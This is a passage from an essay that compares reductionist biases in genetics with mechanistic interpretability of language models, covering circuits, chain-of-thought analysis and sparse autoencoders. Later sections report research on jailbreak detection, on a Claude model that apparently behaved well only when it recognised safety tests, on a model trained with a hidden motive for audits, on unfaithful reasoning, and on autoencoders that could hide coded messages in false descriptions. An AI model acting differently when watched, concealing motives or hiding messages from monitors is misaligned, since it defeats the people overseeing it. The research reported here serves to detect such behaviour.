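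Researchers have since asked when unnatural activations matter. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural and altered activations for three common methods and found that all three moved activations away from their normal distribution. This is hard to avoid even when the replacement values come from real inputs. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

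Grant and colleagues consider such a departure harmless if the later layers respond as they would have to a natural activation, and harmful if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour that nobody is measuring. The same departure can be harmless for a claim about the output but harmful for a claim about an intermediate layer. They reduced the problem by training the intervention to stay close to natural activations. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this training reduces all departures without singling out the harmful ones. It provides cases in which researchers know which interventions are misleading and can therefore score methods for detecting them. It is still unknown how often the problem has distorted published findings.

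### Which control answers which mistake

No single control deals with all three biases, and some controls that look similar answer different questions.

| Possible mistake | Control | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The part serves every task (bias 14) | Remove it during other tasks, and remove their circuits during this one | The harm is about the same |
| The part affects things nobody measured (biases 14 and 15) | Test more traits, tasks and conditions | New deficits appear |
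| Other parts share the job or take over (bias 15) | Remove likely substitutes together, and measure direct effects separately | Joint removal does more harm than the separate removals add up to |
| Any disturbance this large would do harm (bias 16) | Remove a random set of the same size and type | The random set does as much harm |
| The method of removal does the damage (bias 16) | In animals, repeat the knockdown where the gene is already missing. In models, compare replacement values and check for unnatural activations | The animal is still harmed, or the effect depends on the value |

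Li and Subramani's random sets control for how much is removed, but removing a circuit can still disturb the residual stream more than removing a random set of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a tighter control for an image model, in which the researchers replaced each ablation with a disturbance of the same size in the same place, but unrelated to what the block had computed. They found that the other blocks' compensation depended on the content removed, not on the size of the disturbance. The fruit fly researchers did roughly the same thing when they knocked down a gene that was already missing, since both experiments keep the intervention but take away its connection to the part.

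### Do the three biases recur?

Damage caused by the experiment itself is the strongest candidate for a bias that both fields share. In flies, blaming the harm from a knockdown on the loss of *pkm* would have implied that the gene has a role in development, which it seems not to have. In language models, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can make a direction seem important when the model doesn't normally use it. Both errors overstate the part's importance, and a further experiment revealed each one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the fly researchers say only that side effects *may* explain their result, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute how far the patching examples apply in practice.

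Only research on language models provides an experiment that exposed deficit reification, which is mistaking what fails without a part for the part's function. Someone who ablated a component circuit, saw accuracy at addition collapse and called it the addition circuit would be overstating its role, as its effect on the other tasks shows. Morgan's remarks show that geneticists recognized the danger, but they don't provide an experiment that exposed such a mistake. The microprocessor is a vivid example, but it comes from outside both sciences.

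Assuming a one-to-one mapping between parts and functions clearly causes errors in both fields, but it often leads researchers to underrate a part, whereas the claim being tested is that reductionist methods overrate the parts. A biologist who studied only the zebrafish mutants would underrate *actc1b*, and a researcher who relied on ablation would underrate the layers that McGrath and colleagues studied. These errors come from studying one part at a time and ignoring what the others do, which is the habit that Wimsatt criticizes. Compensation is common in organisms and in language models, so these are more than isolated exceptions to the claim.

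## Drawing the system's boundary too narrowly

Removing parts of a system shows which of them a behaviour depends on, but only if the researcher has drawn the system's boundary widely enough. Ablating parts inside the boundary will not reveal any of the mechanism that lies outside it.

Interface determinism (bias 3), the assumption that only what crosses a system's boundary matters, makes it easy to draw that boundary too narrowly. Wimsatt describes two forms of it. In black-box behaviourism, all that matters about a system is how it responds to its inputs. In black-world perspectivalism, all that matters about the environment is what it sends into the system and how it responds to the system's outputs. A factory manager who knew customers only through their orders and complaints could plan production quite well, but would have no idea why if the orders stopped. Wimsatt adds that both forms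 make it impossible to analyse functions, because what a part is for depends on the larger system it belongs to.

According to Wimsatt, most reductionist successes that stay inside a narrow boundary come from redefining the problem as one that researchers can solve by studying a manageable subsystem. To solve the original problem, reductionists often have to extend the boundary to include some of the environment, so they become more holistic as they succeed.

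### Heredity without development

In the nineteenth century, a "genetic" study traced development, such as the growth of intelligence from birth to maturity. *The Emergence of Genetics* (Olby 1990) explains that "inheritance" then covered development and evolution as well as the transmission of traits. Biologists later used "heredity" for transmission alone, and the new field of genetics adopted this narrower meaning.

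Morgan began as an embryologist, which helps explain his 1909 complaint that Mendel's theory did not account for how traits arise. *The Embryological Origins of the Gene Theory* (Gilbert, 1978) shows that Morgan thought Mendelism revived preformation, the old idea that an organism's characteristics already exist in the egg or sperm. He preferred epigenesis, the view that they arise through processes in the developing embryo.

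This preference affected how Morgan read his own experiments. A female hickory aphid with 12 chromosomes can lay eggs that become females, which also have 12, or males, which have 10. The cell biologist Edmund Wilson saw this as confirming the theory that chromosomes determine sex. Morgan concluded nearly the opposite. He reasoned that since the mother had all 12 chromosomes when the eggs formed, sex had to depend on whatever in the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus, moved two of them out. Why some eggs lose chromosomes was a good question, but his focus on it kept him from accepting the simpler point that the chromosomes made a difference.

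In *The Theory of the Gene* (1917), Morgan defended the approach he had once attacked. He reported complaints that geneticists ignored the organism as a whole and had reduced heredity to shuffling and dealing cards. He replied that the critics were confusing the sorting of genes into eggs and sperm with the process that makes cells differ from one another. Every cell in the body receives the full set of genes, so that sorting can't explain the differences between kinds of cells. He wanted to keep the two questions apart "for the present at least", and admitted that this was largely a matter of expediency.

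Morgan also answered claims by Goldschmidt and Castle, two of the critics who wanted to bring development back into the theory of heredity. Goldschmidt argued that gypsy moths pass on factors for femaleness through the cytoplasm, because these factors go only from mothers to daughters. Morgan pointed out that female moths have a chromosome that also goes only from mothers to daughters, so the breeding results fit either explanation.

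Castle seemed to think that selection could direct how a gene itself changed. Morgan had evidence against this from flies with notched wings. He kept breeding from the females with the smallest notches until at least half of those with the *notch* gene had normal wings. When he crossed these females with males from any other stock, the full notch came back in all the daughters that inherited the gene. Selection had favoured a second gene that hid the effect of the *notch* gene, which had not changed.

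In *Variation Due to Change in the Individual Gene* (1922), Muller argues for the split on the grounds that very different mutations are equally heritable. His argument rests on the claim that a gene's defining property is causing the cell to make more of the same gene. If the gene changes by accident, the cell copies the changed version just as accurately. The traits a gene affects are the product of a finely balanced system of reactions involving countless genes. Different mutations at one site in *Drosophila* can shorten the wing, disfigure the thorax or kill the fly.

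### Constant factors

Robert explains how researchers in developmental biology can distort their explanations by drawing a system's boundary for convenience. Development depends on many things besides genes, including the contents of the egg and conditions outside it. Researchers who compare genotypes hold these other factors constant, then leave them out of the explanation and attribute the whole process to genes.

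One of Morgan's experiments shows what a narrow boundary can leave out. Sebright bantam cocks have feathers like a hen's. When Morgan crossed Sebrights with game bantams, whose cocks have the usual male plumage, the first-generation cocks were hen-feathered and the second generation contained both kinds. One or two genes therefore seemed to control the difference. Morgan then castrated hen-feathered cocks, and their new feathers grew in like those of a normal male. The genes affected plumage only through the testes, which apparently release a substance that suppresses male feathers. Every cock in the crosses had testes, so the crosses alone could not have shown that testes mattered.

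Holding factors constant can also make genes look less important than they are. According to Gilbert's 1978 paper, Morgan argued in 1910 that the cytoplasm must be the real site of change in an embryo because the chromosomes stay the same throughout. An embryologist who compares cells with the same genes will naturally look for differences in the cytoplasm, while a geneticist who compares flies raised the same way will look for differences in the genes. Both may explain the differences correctly, but neither comparison shows that the constant factor has no effect.

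### The case for a narrow boundary

Studying transmission separately from development was productive. Morgan argued that biologists who used embryology to interpret breeding data had too often harmed both subjects, and his own reasoning about the aphids supports this claim. Geneticists mapped chromosomes without knowing what any gene did chemically, and they might have waited decades to do so if they had insisted on explaining development first.

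Morgan also said openly what the approach left out. He thought embryology might eventually yield more important discoveries than genetics, and that the two fields might merge. He kept working on development and published *Embryology and Genetics* in 1934. *Thomas Hunt Morgan and the invisible gene* (2018) notes that his contemporaries and later historians nevertheless saw him as the person who separated the gene from the whole organism.

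He nevertheless overstated what genetics had achieved. In a 1916 book he wrote that the traditional problem of heredity had been solved, and he stood by this in 1917, explaining that his more cautious remarks were about future problems. But as Wimsatt describes it, the traditional problem had also included the origin of traits.

Development was slow to return to evolutionary theory. By the time of Jacob and Monod's work on the lac operon, the theory included genetics but still largely left out development. In 2006, Wimsatt credited evolutionary developmental biology with repairing this split over the previous two decades. Some biologists also wanted to include ecology, because conditions outside the organism often switch genes on.

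Even to explain how genes are copied, biologists had to draw the system's boundary wider than the gene. Muller had warned that biologists assumed, perhaps without good reason, that the gene largely copies itself and the rest of the cell just supplies material. Wimsatt cites later work that treats the whole cell as the right unit for understanding gene replication.

Gilbert (1998), in *Bearing Crosses*, describes the reunion of embryology and genetics as a merger of equals and criticises geneticists for telling this history as though embryology had failed until genetics rescued it.

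### One token at a time

A language model produces an answer one token at a time. After each run, a separate procedure uses the model's scores to pick a token, and the program adds that token to the text and runs the model again. Circuit researchers usually explain a single run, with the weights fixed. This leaves out the training that set the weights, the text the model wrote in earlier runs, and any other source of text, such as a search engine, a calculator or another model.

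Wu and Barez (2025) say in *Query Circuits* that every existing circuit-finding method, including their own, handles only single-token outputs. Their method explains a model's answer to a particular question, whereas most methods average over a set of prompts. They tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. On astronomy questions, a standard method needed about a quarter of the connections in a small Llama model to do better than a random selection of connections. The standard method often failed on a question but succeeded on a paraphrase of it, so Wu and Barez searched for many candidate circuits and kept the best. On average, a circuit with 1.3% of the connections then recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a question.

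They measured performance by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. A circuit that recovers this difference explains why the model gave "A" a higher probability than "B", "C" and "D". Wu and Barez motivate their work with a medical system that decides whether a patient needs surgery, where doctors must be able to check the reasoning. If the system wrote several paragraphs before deciding, a circuit for one letter would explain much less than the doctors need to check.

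The single-token boundary has a good justification, though. Once the weights are fixed, the scores for the next token depend only on the tokens already in the text, whether a user, a calculator or the model wrote them. For a single run, black-world perspectivalism is almost literally true, and a researcher can study the run without knowing where the text came from, much as a geneticist can follow a mutation without knowing how it deforms a wing. The boundary becomes a problem when someone uses the circuit to explain the whole answer.

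### Written reasoning as part of the mechanism

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some problems seem to require these steps. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied three tasks, including deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros and whether a path connects two points in a network. Using a simplified mathematical model of how much information a language model can move through its attention, they proved that each task needs Ω(n) reasoning tokens for inputs of size n, meaning the number must grow at least in proportion to n. Much as the proof predicts, leading reasoning models used roughly twice as many tokens when the input was twice as long, and failed when the researchers restricted them to fewer.

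Suppose a model is asked which digit is more common in 1 0 1 1 0 1 1. It might write down how far the ones are ahead of the zeros after each digit: 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. The forward pass that produces the answer then only has to check whether the last number is positive. Someone who traced only that pass would find a circuit that reads the sign of a number, and might wrongly conclude that it counts the digits.

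The same boundary can make other parts look useless. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 written steps, all of which must be right, and an attention head raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99%. The model succeeds 82% of the time with the head (0.99²⁰) and 12% of the time without it (0.9²⁰). If the head does nothing in the final run, a researcher who ablates it only in that run, with the steps already written, will measure no effect. Fixing the text hides the head's influence on the steps, just as freezing attention hides the reasons for an attention pattern.

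Several teams have begun to include the written steps. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) applies activation patching across a chain of thought for mathematical word problems in one fairly small model. It describes a set of attention heads that the model uses as the reasoning proceeds, but cautions against calling them a pure reasoning circuit, because ablating them suggested that they also have other functions, such as keeping the question separate from the worked examples and putting the answer in the right place. The experiment still measures every effect at the first token of the final answer, so it extends the boundary only on the input side.

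*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits behind written deductions, mostly using artificial problems with an explicit logical structure. Because it concentrates on attention, it may leave out some of the computation done by MLP blocks.

One could in principle build a single circuit for an entire chain of thought. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) rejects this as too expensive and too detailed to compare with the written argument, and builds a circuit for each sentence instead. To decide which tokens in a sentence to trace, it starts with the ones where the model was most uncertain, as measured by entropy:

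H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token. If the model is evenly split between two tokens, H is 1 bit. If it gives one of them 99%, H is 0.08 bits. Uncertainty is a rough guide, because a model may be split between "so" and "therefore" even when the choice makes no difference. The method therefore also estimates how necessary each token is to the reasoning.

The title of that paper points to a reason for caution. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A model might reach an answer immediately, then write a justification that has no influence on it. A researcher who treated that text as part of the mechanism would overstate its role. Tomlinson and colleagues' result shows that some written reasoning influences the answer, but not that all of it does.

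Tools extend the system's boundary further. If a model sends 347 × 29 to a calculator, receives 10,063 and repeats the number, the circuit for the answer is a copying circuit. It may be an accurate account of that run, but the calculator did the multiplication. Other AI agents make this problem worse, since their messages may depend on what the first model told them earlier. The circuit experiments described here include neither tools nor other agents.

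### The history of the weights

Most interpretability researchers treat a trained model as static, as Barez and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey. Naomi Saphra argued in 2023 that this is a mistake, because someone who looks only at the finished model may misjudge where a structure came from or what it is for.

Two models with the same design can develop different mechanisms because of their data. Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences. The models learned to use examples in the prompt only when items appeared in bursts and the data included many rare classes. When the same content was spread evenly, they stored the answers in their weights instead. Later work found that the ability to use examples could disappear with further training, even while the model's predictions were still improving.

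Mechanisms can change without such an obvious sign. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found that some induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, turn into heads that represent the task shown by a set of examples. In other models, the components that carry out an algorithm changed while the algorithm stayed the same. A circuit verified at one point in training may therefore be wrong for the same model later.

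Researchers can test the influence of training directly by continuing to train copies of a partly trained model in two ways that differ in one factor, then comparing the results. This resembles raising genetically identical plants in different conditions. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which poor data caused permanent deficits when used early in training but not later. Nobody could have inferred this timing from the finished weights alone.

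Such experiments are rare for large models because they are expensive. In one 2026 study, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the data differently. They showed that filtering could remove knowledge they used as a proxy for dangerous biological capabilities. This is strong evidence that the data caused the knowledge, but it doesn't show which circuits the models use.

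Studying a finished model is still legitimate. If two training runs ended with identical weights, the models would behave identically, so the weights are enough to explain what a model computes now, but not why it computes that or whether a model with slightly different training would do the same.

### A limit of scope or an error

A narrow boundary is an error only if someone claims more than the boundary allows. Morgan acknowledged a limit when he proposed postponing questions about development, and that limit was fruitful. But he went too far when he said that the traditional problem of heredity had been solved, because explaining how genes are transmitted did not answer a question about development that was still open.

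Interface determinism therefore only partly meets the test for recurrence in genetics. The castrated bantams show that a biologist who ignored the rest of the body could credit a gene with too much. But Morgan himself found that the gene's effect depended on the body around it, and he had not published the mistaken version first. His actual overstatement was about how fully he had solved a problem, and no single experiment refuted it.

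Interpretability researchers make the same kind of simplification, but there is even less evidence that it has led them into error. Wu and Barez state the single-token limit of their analysis, and the studies of written reasoning are careful about their own limits. Tomlinson and colleagues show that on some tasks a circuit for the final token can't be the whole explanation, but they don't show that anyone has published such a circuit as the whole explanation. To demonstrate an error, someone would have to take a published circuit that supposedly explains how a model solves a problem, change the written steps or the training, and show that the circuit had been credited with work done elsewhere. The test could also show that a component had been given too little credit, as it would for the head that matters in all 20 steps and does nothing at the end.

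## Treating one level or one tool as sufficient

A researcher can draw a system's boundary widely enough and still go wrong by describing everything inside it in terms of one kind of part. Wimsatt's catalogue includes four such mistakes, which are easy to confuse.

Entificational anchoring (bias 4) is the assumption that every description must refer to entities at one favoured level, usually because those entities are conspicuous or look like building blocks. Wimsatt gives the example of evolutionary theorists who treat genes as more important than anything at higher levels. Level completion (4a) is the belief that a complete description of one level would be enough to solve problems at other levels. His example is the Human Genome Project.

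Extra-perspectival blindness (bias 19), which Wimsatt also calls perceptual focus, is the assumption that an approach can explain everything about a system if it has already explained a great deal. Behaviourists, for instance, thought every problem in psychology was a problem about behaviour. Tool-binding (bias 20) means choosing problems to suit a tool, as when a geneticist who has spent years mastering *Drosophila* looks for questions that can be studied in flies.

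People can make one of these mistakes without the others. A biologist who catalogues a cell's proteins because the laboratory owns an expensive machine for it is tool-bound, but needn't believe that proteins explain everything. Wimsatt thinks tool-binding can be an efficient division of labour if a tool is hard to master, or if researchers have accumulated a lot of data with it, as they have with *Drosophila*. He considers it a problem only when it leads to entificational anchoring or makes researchers ignore the damage their experiments do.

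### What the genome sequence delivered

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and aimed to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Wimsatt mentions it only in passing and doesn't say who argued that the sequence would be sufficient. But in the same paper he criticises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's image of a library of all possible DNA sequences, arguing that nobody can work out traits from sequences without also knowing about the cell's proteins, how the cell works as a whole, and how biological structures take in influences from their environment.

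Some supporters of the Human Genome Project promised a great deal. The molecular biologist Walter Gilbert looked forward to holding up a compact disc with a person's sequence on it and saying "Here is a human being; it's me!" When scientists announced a draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said it would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases.

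The human genome sequence made genes much easier to find. Researchers knew the approximate location of the Huntington's disease gene by 1983 but took another ten years to identify it. With a reference sequence, they could have started from a list of the genes in that region. The sequence also showed that humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, although many biologists had expected up to 100,000. A millimetre-long roundworm has about as many, so the number of genes evidently explains little about an organism's complexity.

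But the sequence did not reveal what most genes do or when cells use them. Since every cell has the full set of genes, a list of them can't by itself explain why a liver cell differs from a nerve cell. It also can't fully explain differences between people. When one identical twin develops schizophrenia, the other also does in about half of cases or fewer, although their DNA is almost the same.

To understand and treat sickle-cell disease, researchers needed experiments on cells as well as the genome sequence. Biologists had known the mutation that causes the disease for decades, but patients with the same mutation can be mildly or severely ill, partly because some keep producing fetal haemoglobin, the form a baby makes before birth. In 2007 and 2008, comparisons of many people's genomes linked differences in fetal haemoglobin to a gene called *BCL11A*, but researchers had to experiment on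 blood-forming cells to learn that the gene's protein suppresses fetal haemoglobin. In 2023 regulators in Britain and the United States approved a treatment that edits DNA controlling this gene in the patient's own cells.

The project's defenders can also argue that its scientists always planned to study more than the human sequence. Their early plans included sequencing yeast, worms and flies for comparison, and in 2003 the American institute that led the project started ENCODE to find out which stretches of DNA are active and in which cells. They would have had little reason to do this work if they had thought the human sequence was sufficient. Wimsatt's criticism therefore applies more to the project's publicity than to its research.

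They also argue that a complete list lets researchers rule things out. If a disease gene must lie in a region that contains twelve genes, it is one of those twelve. A partial list doesn't support this inference.

### Listing every feature

Some interpretability researchers wanted a complete list of a model's features for the same reason. Their plan, known as enumerative safety, was to list everything a model represents and check that nothing on the list is dangerous. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, came to think that many people, perhaps most, were excited about sparse autoencoders because they saw them as a step towards enumerative safety. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been similar: to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components.

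Ruling out danger this way requires a list that is very nearly complete. Suppose a list contains 99% of a model's features, and the model has ten dangerous features. If omissions were random, the chance that the list misses at least one of the ten would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The real chance is probably higher, because dangerous features are presumably rare and dictionaries tend to recover common features first.

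Actual dictionaries were much less complete than this. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best available sparse autoencoders into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He extrapolated this from scaling curves, which Nanda replied are hard to get right. Still, Bushnaq convincingly explains that few people had noticed because papers reported the damage as a change in prediction error. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, but it undoes far more training.

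Even a complete list of features would not show how they interact. The 30 million features in Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs. If a harmful behaviour came from a combination of two harmless features, someone could inspect every feature on the list and miss it.

### Is there one true decomposition?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue roughly as follows against the idea that a model has one correct list of features to find:

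1. Interpretability researchers want mechanistic explanations, which show how organised parts and their activities produce a phenomenon.
2. In the life sciences, mechanisms are nested inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, but it has its own mechanism of opening and closing ion channels.
3. None of these levels is the only mechanistic one, and the lower ones are not more real or important than the higher ones.
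4. Which level matters most depends on what the researcher wants to do, such as control a model's outputs or detect deception.

They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it matches a network's unique real structure. On this view, feature splitting isn't necessarily a sign of a problem.

The argument works well against the idea that only one level is correct, but it is weaker against the idea that only one decomposition within a level is correct. Anatomists can study a heart as an organ or as a collection of cells, but at the level of the organ, dividing it into chambers and valves is better than cutting it into equal cubes. Two autoencoders of the same size that differ only in their random seeds describe the same level, so nested mechanisms can't explain why their decompositions differ.

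An obvious reply to Williams and colleagues is that some decompositions predict and control a system better than others. For example, suppose that a layer's activation consists of two numbers, u and v, and that the next layer computes

output = max(u, 0) + max(v, 0)

Someone could also describe the activation by p = u + v and q = u − v, since u and v can be recovered exactly from these. In the original description, raising u from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output, whatever v is. In the new one, raising q from 0 to 2 adds 1 when p is 0 and nothing when p is 2. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but u and v are better for planning an intervention because each has a separate effect.

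Williams and colleagues can accept all this, since it relies on their own standard. But if one decomposition were best for every purpose, they would have to choose it by that standard, and they would have little left to dispute with someone who called it the true one. Whether such a decomposition exists is an empirical question that philosophy can't settle.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata proposes decomposing a model into its own neurons, which require no second network to find. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, once helped convince the field that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but now thinks this was a misreading. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% remained unexplained.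 Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the chosen thresholds, and the work is disputed, as reflected in the title of The Information's article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. If the work holds up, researchers will have a decomposition that doesn't vary with a seed or dictionary size. They would still have to show that it is the best one for prediction and control, because a neuron can be easy to label without being a useful unit of explanation.

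In a footnote, Williams and colleagues say that interpretability researchers can safely dismiss the charge of reductionism, because a mechanistic approach needn't favour lower levels. This is a better defence of the method than of its users, since the same paper quotes researchers who describe their goal as finding the "true" features, which looks very much like entificational anchoring.

### The test on harmful requests

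In an April 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. It described both goals without mentioning a problem the autoencoders were supposed to solve. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that the team spent the first half of that year improving measures such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, and didn't learn much from it.

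Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 on whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including those that use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not used in training. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking the model only to repeat a dangerous-looking text in capitals.

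The standard method for such a task is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Smith and colleagues expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. They found the opposite:

| Detector | On familiar kinds of prompt | On unfamiliar kinds |
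|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Perfect (1.0) | Almost perfect (0.999) |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit the training data | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Almost perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The scores in brackets are the probability that the detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seem to have discarded relevant information. Linear probes trained on autoencoder reconstructions instead of the original activations scored about 0.04–0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts, but almost the same on familiar ones.

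The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the training data. A feature for question marks was among the best at separating the two kinds of training prompt, which led the team to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the detectors, so the autoencoders contributed to the excellent score of the linear probe, which outperformed them. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

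Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this and similar failures elsewhere, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They described their own position as "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". They were also unsure whether the "true concepts" that autoencoders were meant to find exist.

Marks thought they had drawn the wrong lesson, because even an autoencoder that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce better detectors. It isn't obvious that a detector generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. Another reader pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the prompts. A linear probe learns the labellers' concept directly, while an autoencoder might have found the model's.

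These objections weaken the result as evidence about whether features correspond to the model's concepts, but not as evidence about usefulness, which the team had set out to test. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports a similar failure, in that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions. It also reports that better reconstruction may not mean better performance on tasks people care about.

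### Choosing the problem first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress on test tasks. Nanda's favourite example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in certain safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Without needing a list of features, researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted this difference while the model ran. The model seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could use them again.

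Nanda still recommends sparse autoencoders for coming up with unexpected explanations, but simpler tools work better for detecting or changing a concept the researcher already has in mind. This supports the view of Williams and colleagues that the best way to analyse a model depends on the purpose, at least for the methods available so far.

Anthropic also moved beyond sparse autoencoders, but for a different reason. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are complex objects that only trained researchers can interpret. A natural language autoencoder instead turns an activation into ordinary text. One copy of the language model writes a description of the activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

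Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated auditors without access to the training data identified the motive 12–15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability methods. The new method was a large improvement, but auditors using it still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

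The descriptions can be wrong. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though the descriptions did become more informative as training went on. In principle, the two copies could learn to use a false detail as a code for something else, which would improve the reconstruction but mislead the reader. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and try to confirm them by other methods. They were right to test the tool on audits as well, since good reconstruction had already proved a poor guide to how useful sparse autoencoders are.

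### Can a field that keeps changing tools be tool-bound?

Anthropic still works on the older tools. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new kind of sparse autoencoder. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the Jacobian lens, another recent method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

Such rapid change doesn't rule out tool-binding, because researchers could adopt a new tool every year and then look for uses for it. How they choose their problems is better evidence. By that standard, the DeepMind team was tool-bound in early 2024, when it defined its goals in terms of sparse autoencoders. By the end of 2025 it was largely no longer so. Lindsey's update likewise starts from problems, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and includes research at several levels of abstraction.

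Nanda's team still fits problems to skills to some extent, because it selects problems partly by asking where interpretability researchers have an advantage over others. This seems sensible only if the skills are broad, and Nanda defines them broadly enough to include investigations that never look inside the model.

Changing tools quickly also gives researchers less time to learn each tool's faults. Fly geneticists have built on each other's results for over a century, and they know their organism's peculiarities. Researchers had used sparse autoencoders on language models for about a year before they documented absorption, and they took longer to show how much features depend on the random seed. The newer tools probably have faults that nobody has found yet.

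### Building models to suit the method

Another option is to change the system to suit the method. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, start from the premise that mechanistic explanation requires assigning each function to a particular part. This is difficult in ordinary neural networks because they spread concepts across many overlapping parts. Seet and colleagues therefore propose systems in which each part can do more by itself but exchanges less information with the others.

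One of their models for this is the generalised additive model, a statistical method that predicts an outcome y from several inputs:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

β₀ is a constant, and each function f depends on only one input. A researcher can study f₁ without knowing anything about x₂, because the effect of x₁ is the same whatever the other inputs are. Studying parts in isolation is completely safe here. The drawback is that the model can't represent interactions unless someone adds terms such as g(x₁, x₂), and the number of possible terms grows very quickly. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples.

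Additive models can compete with neural networks on small tables of data, but not on language. Seet and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising long connections made networks more modular and only slightly reduced performance, but the tasks were small. They also argue that truly localised systems may need different hardware, and they rate three of the six kinds they discuss as speculative. Nobody has yet built a competitive language model this way.

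If someone built a language model with its functions localised in separate parts, an analysis of those parts could be valid. Mendel had to find peas that suited his method, and he could infer little about other traits from their simplicity, whereas an engineer who builds and deploys a localised model needs to explain only that model. It would be a mistake to treat success on such models as evidence that the same analysis works on ordinary ones. If the localised models performed worse, most people would keep using models that the method can't explain.

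### What the two sciences share

Tool-binding clearly occurred in interpretability, and it probably led researchers to overestimate what features could do, an error that the comparison with linear probes revealed. It doesn't pass the test for recurrence, because genetics has no matching error. Wimsatt presents geneticists' attachment to *Drosophila* as a reasonable choice and doesn't identify a false conclusion that resulted from it.

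Level completion comes closer. People in both fields hoped that a complete inventory of one kind of part would answer questions at other levels. Geneticists got their inventory, and many of those questions remained open. But the twin comparisons that refute the strongest version of the hope were available before the genome project began, so the genome sequence did not reveal a mistake that careful geneticists were making. In interpretability, nobody has produced a complete list of features. The failures so far show that the existing lists are incomplete or hard to use, but they can't show whether a complete list would be sufficient.

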